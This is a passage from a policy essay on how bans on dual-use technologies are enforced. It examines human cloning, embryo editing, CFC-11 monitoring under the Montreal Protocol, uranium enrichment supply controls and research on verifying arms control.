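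There is even less enforcement between states. France and Germany planned a binding worldwide ban, but in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, with no inspectors, that called on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning. Eighty-four countries voted for it, while Britain and South Korea, which both had an interest in research cloning, voted against it. As in Congress, the ban's supporters wanted to forbid research cloning as well as reproductive cloning, and so lost the backing of countries that would have agreed to outlaw cloned babies. The Council of Europe did produce a binding protocol against reproductive cloning, which had 19 signatories by the time of the National Research Council's report, but Britain and Germany were not among them.

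### The Clonaid affair

Clonaid, the Raëlian company, came closest to testing these controls in public. Its director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, and two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, spoke at a National Academies workshop in August 2001. All three represented organisations that had announced plans to clone people. They relied on private money and worked outside universities, so most of the American rules did not apply to them.

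FDA investigators had already visited Clonaid's laboratory in the spring of 2001. Mark Hunt, a West Virginia lawyer, had paid for the laboratory, in a disused school in Nitro, because he hoped to clone his baby son, who had died after heart surgery. By later accounts, the investigators found good equipment and a young researcher practising on cow ovaries from a slaughterhouse. Boisselier agreed not to attempt cloning in the United States until the law was clear, and Hunt ended his support that summer. The FDA sent a second letter in July, restating its authority. The New Atlantis reports that the 1998 letter led to no follow-up, which seems inconsistent with these events.

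Administrative enforcement worked in Nitro without a trial. But Clonaid had made the inspectors' task unusually easy by publicising its plans, and its researcher was far from achieving a human pregnancy.

On 27 December 2002 Boisselier announced at a press conference in Florida that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before, outside the United States. A DNA comparison between the child and the woman she was said to be cloned from could have shown within days whether the claim was true. Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, agreed to arrange one but gave up in January because Clonaid wouldn't give his experts access to the family. He said the claim might be a hoax. A Florida lawyer then asked a court to appoint a guardian for the baby. Boisselier testified that the child was in Israel, and the judge dismissed the case because he had no jurisdiction.

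If Eve had existed, the American authorities could have done very little, because they had closed off one site and had no means of examining another abroad. Clonaid probably never had a clone to hide, so the affair doesn't show how well routine inspection would work against a competent clinic operating in secret.

### Law, taboo, medical failure and weak demand

The United States fits Greely's point that clones are missing even where no statute forbids them. The National Research Council predicted that a voluntary moratorium would fail there because many private clinics had access to reproductive technology, and that a statutory ban would need substantial penalties to have any effect. Congress passed no ban, and no clones appeared. Existing law may still have had a small effect, since the FDA's visit ended one project and the prospect of similar visits probably encouraged other would-be cloners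 to look abroad.

Taboo seems to have worked mainly on people with the necessary skill. Antinori, Zavos and Boisselier were willing to defy scientific opinion, but as far as anyone has shown, they had never cloned an animal. Scientists who had cloned animals stayed away from human cloning. When the Shanghai team announced its cloned macaques, one member said there was "no intention to apply this method to humans", according to National Geographic's *Monkey Clones Created in the Lab. Now What?* (2018). The taboo didn't stop the work on monkeys, although a method for cloning monkeys is one of the last steps before a method for cloning people. The US National Institutes of Health awarded more than three dozen grants for that work between 1991 and 2004.

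The order of events supports the medical explanation. Enthusiasm for cloning people peaked between 1997 and 2003, but nobody cloned a monkey from a body cell until 2018. So for most of the time the ban appears to have held, people who wanted to break it probably couldn't have succeeded even if no government had interfered. Failures haven't stopped people from selling cloned dogs, but breeders can accept losses that would be unacceptable in human pregnancies. Boisselier argued that ordinary human reproduction often fails too. The National Research Council replied that ordinary failures mostly happen so early that the woman never notices, while cloned animals often die late in pregnancy or after birth.

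Few people kept trying once the method improved because demand was weak. Hunt wanted his son back, and a clone would not have brought him back. Zavos spoke of infertile men, who can usually use donor sperm. A client would have to want a genetic copy badly enough to pay for dozens of surrogates and accept a high risk that the child would die.

Medical failure and weak demand therefore seem to explain most of the record, with taboo helping to deter the few people who might have succeeded. The effect of the law is harder to judge because it depends partly on the medical problems. The FDA's stated reason for refusing permission is safety, and its review procedures do not cover ethical objections. If someone made cloning safe, the agency would lose its grounds for refusal, and it is unclear how much of the US ban would remain.

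### The same clinics, with fewer people involved

Embryo editing usually uses CRISPR, a molecular tool that finds and changes a chosen stretch of DNA. An embryologist can inject it into an egg along with the sperm, or shortly afterwards. The rest is ordinary IVF. The couple supply their own eggs and sperm and the mother carries the pregnancy, so the project needs no donors, surrogates or removal of nuclei, and might involve one woman instead of 121.

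Embryo editing would also be harder to detect than cloning. IVF led to about 96,000 births in the United States in 2023, according to Undark, and an edited embryo looks like any other when a doctor transfers it. A DNA test could identify a clone by comparing it with the original, but a corrected gene may look exactly like the healthy version most people have. Lucas Harrington, who went on to co-found an editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

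Editing also offers parents something they already want, a child free of a serious inherited disease. Most couples at risk can get this from IVF with genetic screening, where the clinic tests the embryos and transfers a healthy one. Greely, the Stanford law professor, therefore thinks editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* (in Italian). But screening may not work for couples who produce too few embryos. The same article describes a Californian who carries the gene variant for a degenerative nerve disorder. He and his partner want three or four children, but three rounds of treatment gave them eight embryos with normal chromosomes, of which only three were free of the variant. Screening can't help if both parents have two copies of a harmful gene, because every embryo inherits the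 disease.

The larger market would be in enhancement. About 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss editing embryos to prevent disease and to increase intelligence and strength. The meeting was also meant to connect companies with investors. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that he believes such companies' real business is improving babies (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, 2026). Cathy Tie, who runs one of them, denies it. Advocacy groups for people with genetic disorders have been less enthusiastic than investors. They were not pursuing commercial embryo editing in June 2026, according to an article summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), a watchdog group that opposes the practice. Many had ethical objections and preferred to work on existing treatments.

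### How He Jiankui got past the controls

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in his trial had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus by washing the sperm, so the experiment exposed the children to the risk of unintended mutations for little benefit.

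Chinese rules already forbade He Jiankui from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, and official investigators in Guangdong province later explained how he evaded them. He raised his own money and kept the project away from his university, which said it had not known about it. He forged an ethics approval. Because China did not allow people with HIV to use this kind of fertility treatment, he sent other men to take the fathers' blood tests. Doctors who didn't know about the editing then transferred the embryos. Eight couples enrolled and one withdrew. A third edited child was born in 2019.

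He Jiankui's method exposes a weakness in relying on clinics as gatekeepers. His experiment required the clinic's cooperation, which he got because its staff trusted false documents. Checking paperwork will stop honest applicants and delay careless ones, but it can miss false documents. Stopping He would have required a telephone call to the hospital named on the ethics form or a test of the embryos.

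No inspector discovered the pregnancies. A journalist found an entry in a clinical trials register just before He Jiankui was due to speak at a conference, and He himself released videos about the twins. He wanted other scientists to know what he had done, so he never meant to keep it secret permanently. Someone who edited embryos for paying customers would have no reason to come forward.

In December 2019, a year after the announcement, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Prosecutors had to use a general medical offence because the rules on embryos were ministry guidelines that carried no criminal penalties. China has since amended its criminal code to cover implanting edited or cloned embryos.

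### An American ban that lasts a year at a time

The United States forbids edited babies through a clause in its annual spending law. Before testing a new drug or biological product on people, a developer must apply to the FDA, and the trial may normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to receive any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Because applications the FDA ignored might otherwise take effect after 30 days, the clause also provides that none of them may take effect. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* identifies the clause as Section 734 of the spending text for the 2027 financial year.

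The clause takes very little work to enforce. It needs no inspectors, and any clinic that transferred an edited embryo without permission would risk its business and its doctors' careers. It does not restrict laboratory research, so a private company may edit embryos as long as nobody uses them to start a pregnancy.

The clause has supporters who agree on little else. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed it in 2015 because the FDA could no longer consider such proposals. *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) defended it on behalf of people worried about a new eugenics, while House members were considering dropping it. The committee restored the clause within weeks. In June 2026 the House passed the FDA's spending bill for 2027 (EIN Presswire, *The Republican Recap*, 2026).

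Still, a clause that expires every year is easier to remove than a statute. The ban's opponents don't need a majority in favour of legalising edited babies, because the ban would lapse if Congress left the clause out of one long bill. The FDA could then consider applications, and would have to decide them mainly on safety and effectiveness.

The clause also deprives the FDA of the information it would normally get from applications. Britain's HFEA still gets such information because it licenses laboratories that edit embryos for research, beginning with one in London in 2016. It knows where these laboratories are and what they intend to do, even though none of them is allowed to start a pregnancy.

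### The companies

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos for research in Oregon, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to use the technique in patients. In 2025, three companies emerged that were considering it: Preventive in San Francisco, Manhattan Genomics in New York, and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 over what its co-founder, Tie, called a conflict between the founders. She launched Origin Genomics the same month.

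By September 2026 Origin had a laboratory in New York, at an address kept secret for security reasons, and a tank of embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Its scientists were taking stem cells from the embryos and testing gene editors on them. NPR's reporter found that the work was at a very early stage. One couple had invested in the company and given it three affected embryos. Their several rounds of IVF had produced a single healthy embryo and ended in a miscarriage. Preventive was also still active.

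Tie says she plans to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban, and to persuade regulators in other countries. She has a personal history with He Jiankui that began after his release, but says he has no part in Origin. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist, worries that the company is giving people false hope and that a hasty mistake would set the field back.

None of these companies seems to have publicly committed to a country for its first pregnancy. Press reports in 2025 said that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates and Bootstrap Bio had considered Honduras. Undark also suggests that companies may offer the service where laws are looser. Charo, who now advises government agencies and private companies, told NPR she feared that "genome-editing tourism" would come next.

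### Whether payoff or technique made the difference

Human cloning and embryo editing both have to go through fertility clinics, and both are illegal in many of the same countries. Editing offers a larger benefit, which may explain why it has attracted a violator, investors and a campaign to change the law, though comparing the two technologies is not a controlled experiment.

The comparison is imperfect because editing is also technically easier than cloning and easier to hide. He Jiankui's case suggests that this mattered a lot. He had no large market in view, and his patients gained almost nothing medically. He stood to gain the prestige of being first, which the would-be cloners of 2001 also wanted. The National Research Council complained that they cared more about being first than about collecting reliable knowledge. He Jiankui succeeded with a handful of couples and some forged papers,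 while cloning would have required a method that didn't yet exist and, judging by the later monkey figures, many surrogates. For people who only wanted to be first, the technical obstacles probably mattered more than the payoff.

The payoff matters more in explaining why companies pursue embryo editing and not cloning. Investors have funded editing because they can imagine many customers, and nobody appears to be raising similar sums to clone people. A profitable technology can also weaken a ban without anyone breaking it, because companies can lobby to change the law. Origin has no need to deceive a clinic if it can convince Congress, and preventing disease in children is a far more persuasive argument in a hearing than wanting a genetic copy.

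Both bans can still work after a few violations, which may not be true of a ban on dangerous AI. Editing didn't come into general use after three edited children were born in China, and the scandal led China to tighten its law. A commercial clinic abroad would be a more serious problem, because it could treat new patients every week. The FDA and the HFEA could investigate doctors in their own countries who helped to send patients there, but the clinic would hold no licence that they could withdraw.

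## Materials, producers and gatekeepers that an agency can trace

An agency that can't reach a violator, such as a clinic abroad with no licence to revoke, may be able to reach its suppliers. Controlling supplies would do little against embryo editing, because every fertility clinic buys much the same equipment. It has worked fairly well against ozone-depleting gases, and less and less well against uranium enrichment.

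### Keeping accounts of an input

The agency first identifies something the forbidden activity needs, such as a chemical, a machine or an AI chip. It registers every producer and requires them to record each transfer. At the end of the year, it checks that opening stock plus production and purchases, minus sales, use and destruction, equals closing stock. If something is missing, inspectors investigate.

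Any of these steps can fail. The agency may pick an input that violators can replace. Uranium enrichers, for example, might one day use lasers instead of the machines that export controls now cover. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes an American laser programme that ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion, so this substitute has been slow to develop. Some inputs are also impossible to register. A South African Government export control list exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and it is hard to see how it could cover them.

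Transfer records are only as reliable as the people who fill them in. exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, which draws on cases of nuclear smuggling, describes middlemen who bought on behalf of weapons programmes and governments that ignored the trade. Even when inspectors know roughly where missing material went, their investigation fails if they have no right to enter the country.

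Reconciliation has a limit even when everybody is honest, because measurements contain errors. Suppose a plant handles 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 0.5%, or 50 tonnes. If inspectors investigate every shortfall above 100 tonnes, they will investigate an honest plant about once in 44 years because of random error. But somebody who diverts 100 tonnes has an even chance of escaping notice, and somebody who diverts 20 tonnes will escape about 19 times in 20. Whether that matters depends on how much harm 20 tonnes can do. Diverting 20 tonnes of an ozone-depleting chemical would hardly affect the ozone layer, but a nuclear weapon needs only about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

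### Tucker's test of governability

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, wanted to know in advance which technologies a government could control. In *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), he and his contributors judged a technology's governability by five characteristics:

- its maturity
- the number of scientific disciplines it combines
- whether it consists mainly of hardware or of intangible information
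- how fast it is advancing
- how far it has spread internationally

They rated each as high, medium or low, and rated the risk of misuse the same way, based on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, what harm could follow and how soon misuse might happen.

Only one of the 14 technologies assessed in Tucker's book, the chemical microprocessing device, ranked high on both risk and governability, according to Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. The device is a miniature reactor that allows precise control of a chemical reaction. Five other technologies, including the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mix of high and medium scores. Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak recommended that governments deal with the microprocessing devices first, because regulation was urgent and likely to work.

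Moodie, a former American arms control official, pointed out that the ratings were subjective. He accepted this because he thought the factors were too varied for an objective standard, but he asked whether another team of equal expertise would have reached the same conclusions. This mattered because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new government office, perhaps attached to the White House, to set priorities with this method. The top group contained only one technology, so changing a single rating could have left the group empty or added a second technology to it.

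Moodie also objected that the method assumes somebody intends harm. The governability score therefore does not include the gain from violation, and two technologies could score the same even if many people wanted to misuse one and nobody the other.

Counting inputs and suppliers leaves less room for judgement. In *Concluding Observations*, Harris compares three technologies this way. Fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and fewer than ten supplied the technology. For biological weapons, exporters controlled more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Cyber weapons needed no special materials, and some 15 billion devices were connected to the internet. Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest of the three to govern and information technology as the hardest. She attributes the difference partly to the fact that governments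 developed nuclear technology and have stayed at the centre of it.

### When a supplier can refuse

A supplier can refuse to cooperate as well as keep records. In his 1986 article *Gatekeepers*, the law professor Reinier Kraakman analysed rules that make third parties, or gatekeepers, liable for misconduct they could have stopped by refusing to cooperate. He set four conditions for using such rules. The misconduct must be serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack enough incentive to refuse without the rules. They must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoers' preferences or market alternatives. Finally, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

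The first two conditions determine whether the state needs to make anyone act as a gatekeeper. If a fine would deter the violator, fining the violator is simpler. Some suppliers refuse suspicious orders without being told to. Harris notes that exporters of nuclear power plants and two synthetic biology associations have committed to screening their customers' orders.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a violator refused by one supplier can try another. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of being willing to break the rules. With five suppliers, the chance that at least one is willing is about 5%. With 500, it is over 99%. But the violator still has to find the willing one, and may have to approach dozens of honest suppliers first. If those suppliers report the request as well as refuse it, the search becomes dangerous for the violator.

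The cost in the fourth condition depends on how much the gatekeeper can see in ordinary business. A chemical company knows the size of an order and the address. It may not know what the buyer will do with the product, just as the doctors who transferred embryos for He Jiankui didn't know he had edited them. If the law punishes suppliers for crimes they couldn't have noticed, they may protect themselves by turning away honest customers too.

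### A small industry with something else to sell

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the stratosphere they release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later extended the treaty to phase them out worldwide by 2010 for almost every use from which the gas could escape.

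CFC production was well suited to control at the source because a few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont alone made about a quarter of it in the 1980s. These companies could also sell the replacements, including HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. This probably made the ban much easier for them to accept. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped factories elsewhere convert or close, and in 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to end its CFC production.

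Each government reports yearly figures to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The treaty defines production as the amount made, minus any amount destroyed or used up as feedstock (raw material for another chemical). Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Officials can get these figures from factories and ports without inspecting refrigerators.

But the accounts have gaps. Producers have to report CFCs made as feedstock, but the treaty doesn't require them to report CFCs that a factory makes and consumes on the same site as one step in a longer process, or CFCs that form as unwanted by-products. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, estimated how much gas these exemptions might hide, using atmospheric measurements and what chemists know about how factories make two common HFCs. By their estimate,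 production of CFC-113 for use in making HFCs grew from about 83,000 tonnes in 2004 to 205,000 in 2019, while the feedstock production that governments reported fell.

The ranges around these estimates are wide (116,000 to 290,000 tonnes for 2019), and leakier factories could explain some of the discrepancy. The missing production may also have been legal, since producers don't have to report intermediates. An agency therefore can't tell from the accounts whether a gap comes from a violation or from exempt production.

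### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The treaty's members can also check by measuring the air. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, has no natural source and stays in the air for about 50 years, according to the Associated Press (2018). Winds spread it around the world, so a few remote stations can measure how much the atmosphere contains. Scientists know roughly how fast sunlight breaks it down in the stratosphere, so they can estimate how much people are releasing.

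Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so its atmospheric concentration should have fallen faster as less of it remained to leak from old foam and equipment. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

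Before anyone could call this a violation, the team had to rule out innocent explanations, most obviously leaks from old foam. Products made before the ban still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, so a small increase in the leakage rate could have produced the extra emissions. But if governments had reported production correctly, the fraction leaking each year would have had to double over 15 years, which the team thought improbable. Emissions were also falling in the United States, where much of the old foam was.

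Changes in stratospheric circulation could also have slowed the decline, and the team estimated from climate models that they might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. They couldn't account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and in the models this happened only if emissions rose. The team concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

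The first clue to the location came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where much of the autumn air arrives from Asia. After 2012, CFC-11 in the autumn samples began to rise and fall with two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. A team led by Matt Rigby, one of Montzka's co-authors, narrowed the search using stations in South Korea and Japan that were close enough to record individual plumes. They modelled the winds to work out which pattern of emissions best explained the readings. In 2019 they reported that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

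*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the region's share of the global increase at around 60%. Emissions of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11 were also high there, which suggested that local factories were producing the gas as well as using it. The source of the other 40% is less clear. Few stations are close enough to industrial regions to trace emissions this way.

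Atmospheric measurements can't identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers and reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted to using CFC-11. Sellers and buyers said CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative. The substitutes that had helped large producers accept the ban were too expensive for small foam makers.

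Chinese authorities then inspected foam companies and shut down illegal production. Montzka's team reported in 2021 that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, which was close to the average for 2008 to 2012. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their level before 2013. The timing suggests that exposure and inspections caused most of the fall, although the measurements can't prove it.

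Opinions differed on how much harm the episode did. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist and outside expert, told the Associated Press that "rogue production" would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer if it continued. The EFCTC, a European fluorocarbon industry body, responded that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect recovery. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the emissions had slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both figures can be right, because the first compares the emissions with all the chlorine already present and the second compares them with its yearly decline. The total damage is not yet known, since much of the illegal gas is probably still inside foam and will leak out over decades.

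About six years passed between the rise in emissions and its publication, and by then the producers had profited from selling their gas. The ban could still work despite this delay because damage to the ozone layer accumulates slowly. Monitoring with the same delay would be almost useless against a technology that does its harm in one use.

The accounts still have a gap one step earlier in production. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, which also destroys ozone. The treaty bans uses that release carbon tetrachloride but allows it as a feedstock, on the assumption that the process consumes nearly all of it. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* found no decline in emissions from eastern China between 2009 and 2016, and signs of a new source in Shandong after 2012. Eastern China was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes a year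 in 2021 and 2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. An agency trying to prevent illegal CFC-11 production could monitor carbon tetrachloride more closely, but it would be monitoring a chemical that other factories use legally.

### Enrichment in a building like any other

Natural uranium is 0.72% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. Enrichment plants raise the proportion by using the small difference in weight between uranium-235 and the more common, heavier uranium-238. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a tube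 at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, driving the heavier molecules towards the wall.

Centrifuges need far fewer steps than diffusion to enrich uranium because they have a higher separation factor, the amount by which one step multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 means multiplying this ratio about 1,240 times. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp, in Physics Today (2008), give a separation factor of at most 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. The minimum number of steps is ln(1,240)/ln(1.004), or nearly 1,800, for diffusion, and about 39 for a centrifuge with a factor of 1.2. Each step of a diffusion plant also needs large compressors.

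A government could hardly hide a diffusion plant, the older kind of uranium enrichment plant. The wartime one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee covered 44 acres, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, who compares the Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The centrifuge plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

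A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, similar to a building that serves food, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium gas leaks out. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp 2008) reported that no publicly known method could identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

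Kemp suggested looking for the uranium hexafluoride that a secret centrifuge plant needs. Inspectors already had the authority to monitor the declared factories that make it. If they kept complete accounts there, a government seeking a secret supply would have to buy the gas on the black market or build a secret factory. Such a factory might be easier to detect than the centrifuge plant because its pipes run above atmospheric pressure, so gas can leak out. Kemp estimated that a factory supplying enough for one bomb a year would leak about 10 grams of the gas a day, which would react with moisture to form particles that don't occur in nature.

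The search would still be far harder than the one for CFC-11. The particles stay in the air for days or weeks, compared with 50 years for CFC-11, so they never build up into a global signal. At 200 to 300 kilometres from their source, they would make up about one part in a billion of the dust in city air, and Kemp couldn't name a laboratory method certain to find them. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* found no robust system in use for detecting secret nuclear work from environmental traces, which it attributed partly to high costs and simple countermeasures.

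### What the centrifuge did to supply controls

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that when inspectors can't find a secret plant, exporting countries can no longer stop it by denying its builders the parts for basic centrifuges. He studied the history of centrifuge programmes and concluded that nearly all states could now build a 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover, because ordinary machine tools and engineering skills had improved enough to make it.

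Kemp's history includes many countries that succeeded with few resources, 14 according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 enriching states had no outside help. Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is mostly management. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

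The governments that caused most concern nevertheless relied on foreign purchases. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves, and many of their purchases were illicit. Pakistan's programme used designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had copied while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya.

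This trade may have slowed its customers. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that Khan's plans were incomplete and described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan took six years to complete its design, by Kemp's estimate, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two on average. The purchases also exposed the buyers to American and British intelligence services, which infiltrated the network, followed parts from the factory that made them, and had a ship carrying them to Libya intercepted in 2003.

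Kemp and his critics are partly describing different countries. Some countries that succeeded without outside help, such as Italy and Sweden, had capable industries and never built a bomb. Several that badly wanted a bomb were poor at running research programmes, so they depended on suppliers whom other governments could watch. Supply controls seem to have been most useful against badly organised governments. Kemp would keep them for that reason and because they hold back high-performance machines. But controls that work only against incompetent violators offer little security, because the next violator may be competent.

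Even the successes depended heavily on intelligence services. Export licensing gave honest companies a reason to refuse Khan's buyers, but stopping the shipment required infiltration and an interception at sea. Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbours and the desire for status. Addressing those reasons requires diplomacy, which a licensing office cannot conduct.

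### Which features mattered

| Feature | CFC-11 | Gaseous diffusion | Basic centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few large firms, later some small illegal plants | A few governments | Nearly any state, according to Kemp |
| Input that is hard to replace | Carbon tetrachloride, which is legal as a feedstock | Uranium hexafluoride, thousands of barriers and compressors, and vast amounts of power | Uranium hexafluoride |
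| Trace | Lasts about 50 years and spreads worldwide | Huge site that gives off a lot of heat | Leaks that inspectors can detect only nearby |
| Legal alternative for the user | Other foaming agents | Imported reactor fuel | Imported reactor fuel |

CFCs and early enrichment were both easy to control because they had few producers, but the advantage was temporary. Small illegal CFC plants appeared in China after the large producers left the market, much as bootleggers replaced brewers under Prohibition. In enrichment, the number of possible producers grew because the necessary skills became common.

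CFC-11 production and uranium enrichment both spread beyond a few producers, but only CFC-11 left a trace that made up for this. Scientists in Hawaii could detect illegal CFC-11 without permission from the country that made it, and the public evidence gave the Chinese government a reason to act. A secret centrifuge plant produces no comparable evidence, so inspectors would have to know where to look before they could measure anything.

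A legal alternative reduces the incentive to cheat only for people who want what it provides. A foam maker wants foam, so a better price for the legal product would have removed most of the reason to cheat. A government that wants electricity can import reactor fuel, often for less than it would cost to enrich its own. But the saving is small. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate that nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more even if enrichment at home cost three times the market price, and a government might pay that for a secure supply. Imported fuel won't satisfy a government that secretly wants a bomb, and a plant that supplies one commercial reactor can make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

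## Telling the forbidden activity from the permitted one

An inspector can count the centrifuges in an enrichment plant and still not know whether the work is lawful, because the same machines can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Other dual-use technologies raise the same problem when the law depends on an activity's purpose, or on a later step that nobody has taken yet.

Even a fairly good inspector will make mostly false accusations if violations are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 laboratories are doing forbidden work. An inspector visits all 1,000, recognises forbidden work 80% of the time and mistakes lawful work for it 10% of the time. She correctly accuses 4 laboratories and wrongly accuses about 100, so about one accusation in 26 is right. The agency could follow each accusation with a longer investigation, but that makes inspection more expensive. If the two kinds of work looked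 so different that she caught 99% of violations and wrongly accused one lawful laboratory in 1,000, about five accusations in six would be right.

### Distinguishability and integration

States face this difficulty when they negotiate over weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that nearly all technology is dual use, so asking whether a particular technology is dual use isn't helpful. They ask instead how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it (integration).

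How easily states can tell a military technology from its civilian version depends partly on how the two look. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, but a microbe grown for a weapon looks like one grown for a vaccine. It also depends on whether the two versions come from the same production lines, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other, since a slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

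A technology's integration with other military and industrial activity matters because inspectors see more than they came to check. If foreign inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones, they may learn trade secrets about its power systems and find weak points in military drones. They would also learn which factories to bomb in a war. A nuclear power station is usually isolated from other military and industrial activity, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

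Low distinguishability therefore increases the monitoring an agreement needs, and high integration reduces the monitoring a state will accept. If an agreement needs more monitoring than a state will accept, it can't be both verifiable and tolerable to that state. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone".

They tested the argument on 24 weapons technologies and checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

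| | Few uses | Many military or civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements with few difficulties over monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

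The most persuasive evidence comes from rockets and satellites, because how easily forbidden uses could be told from permitted ones changed for each while the same two superpowers were negotiating. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from known launch pads, while the missiles had moved into silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

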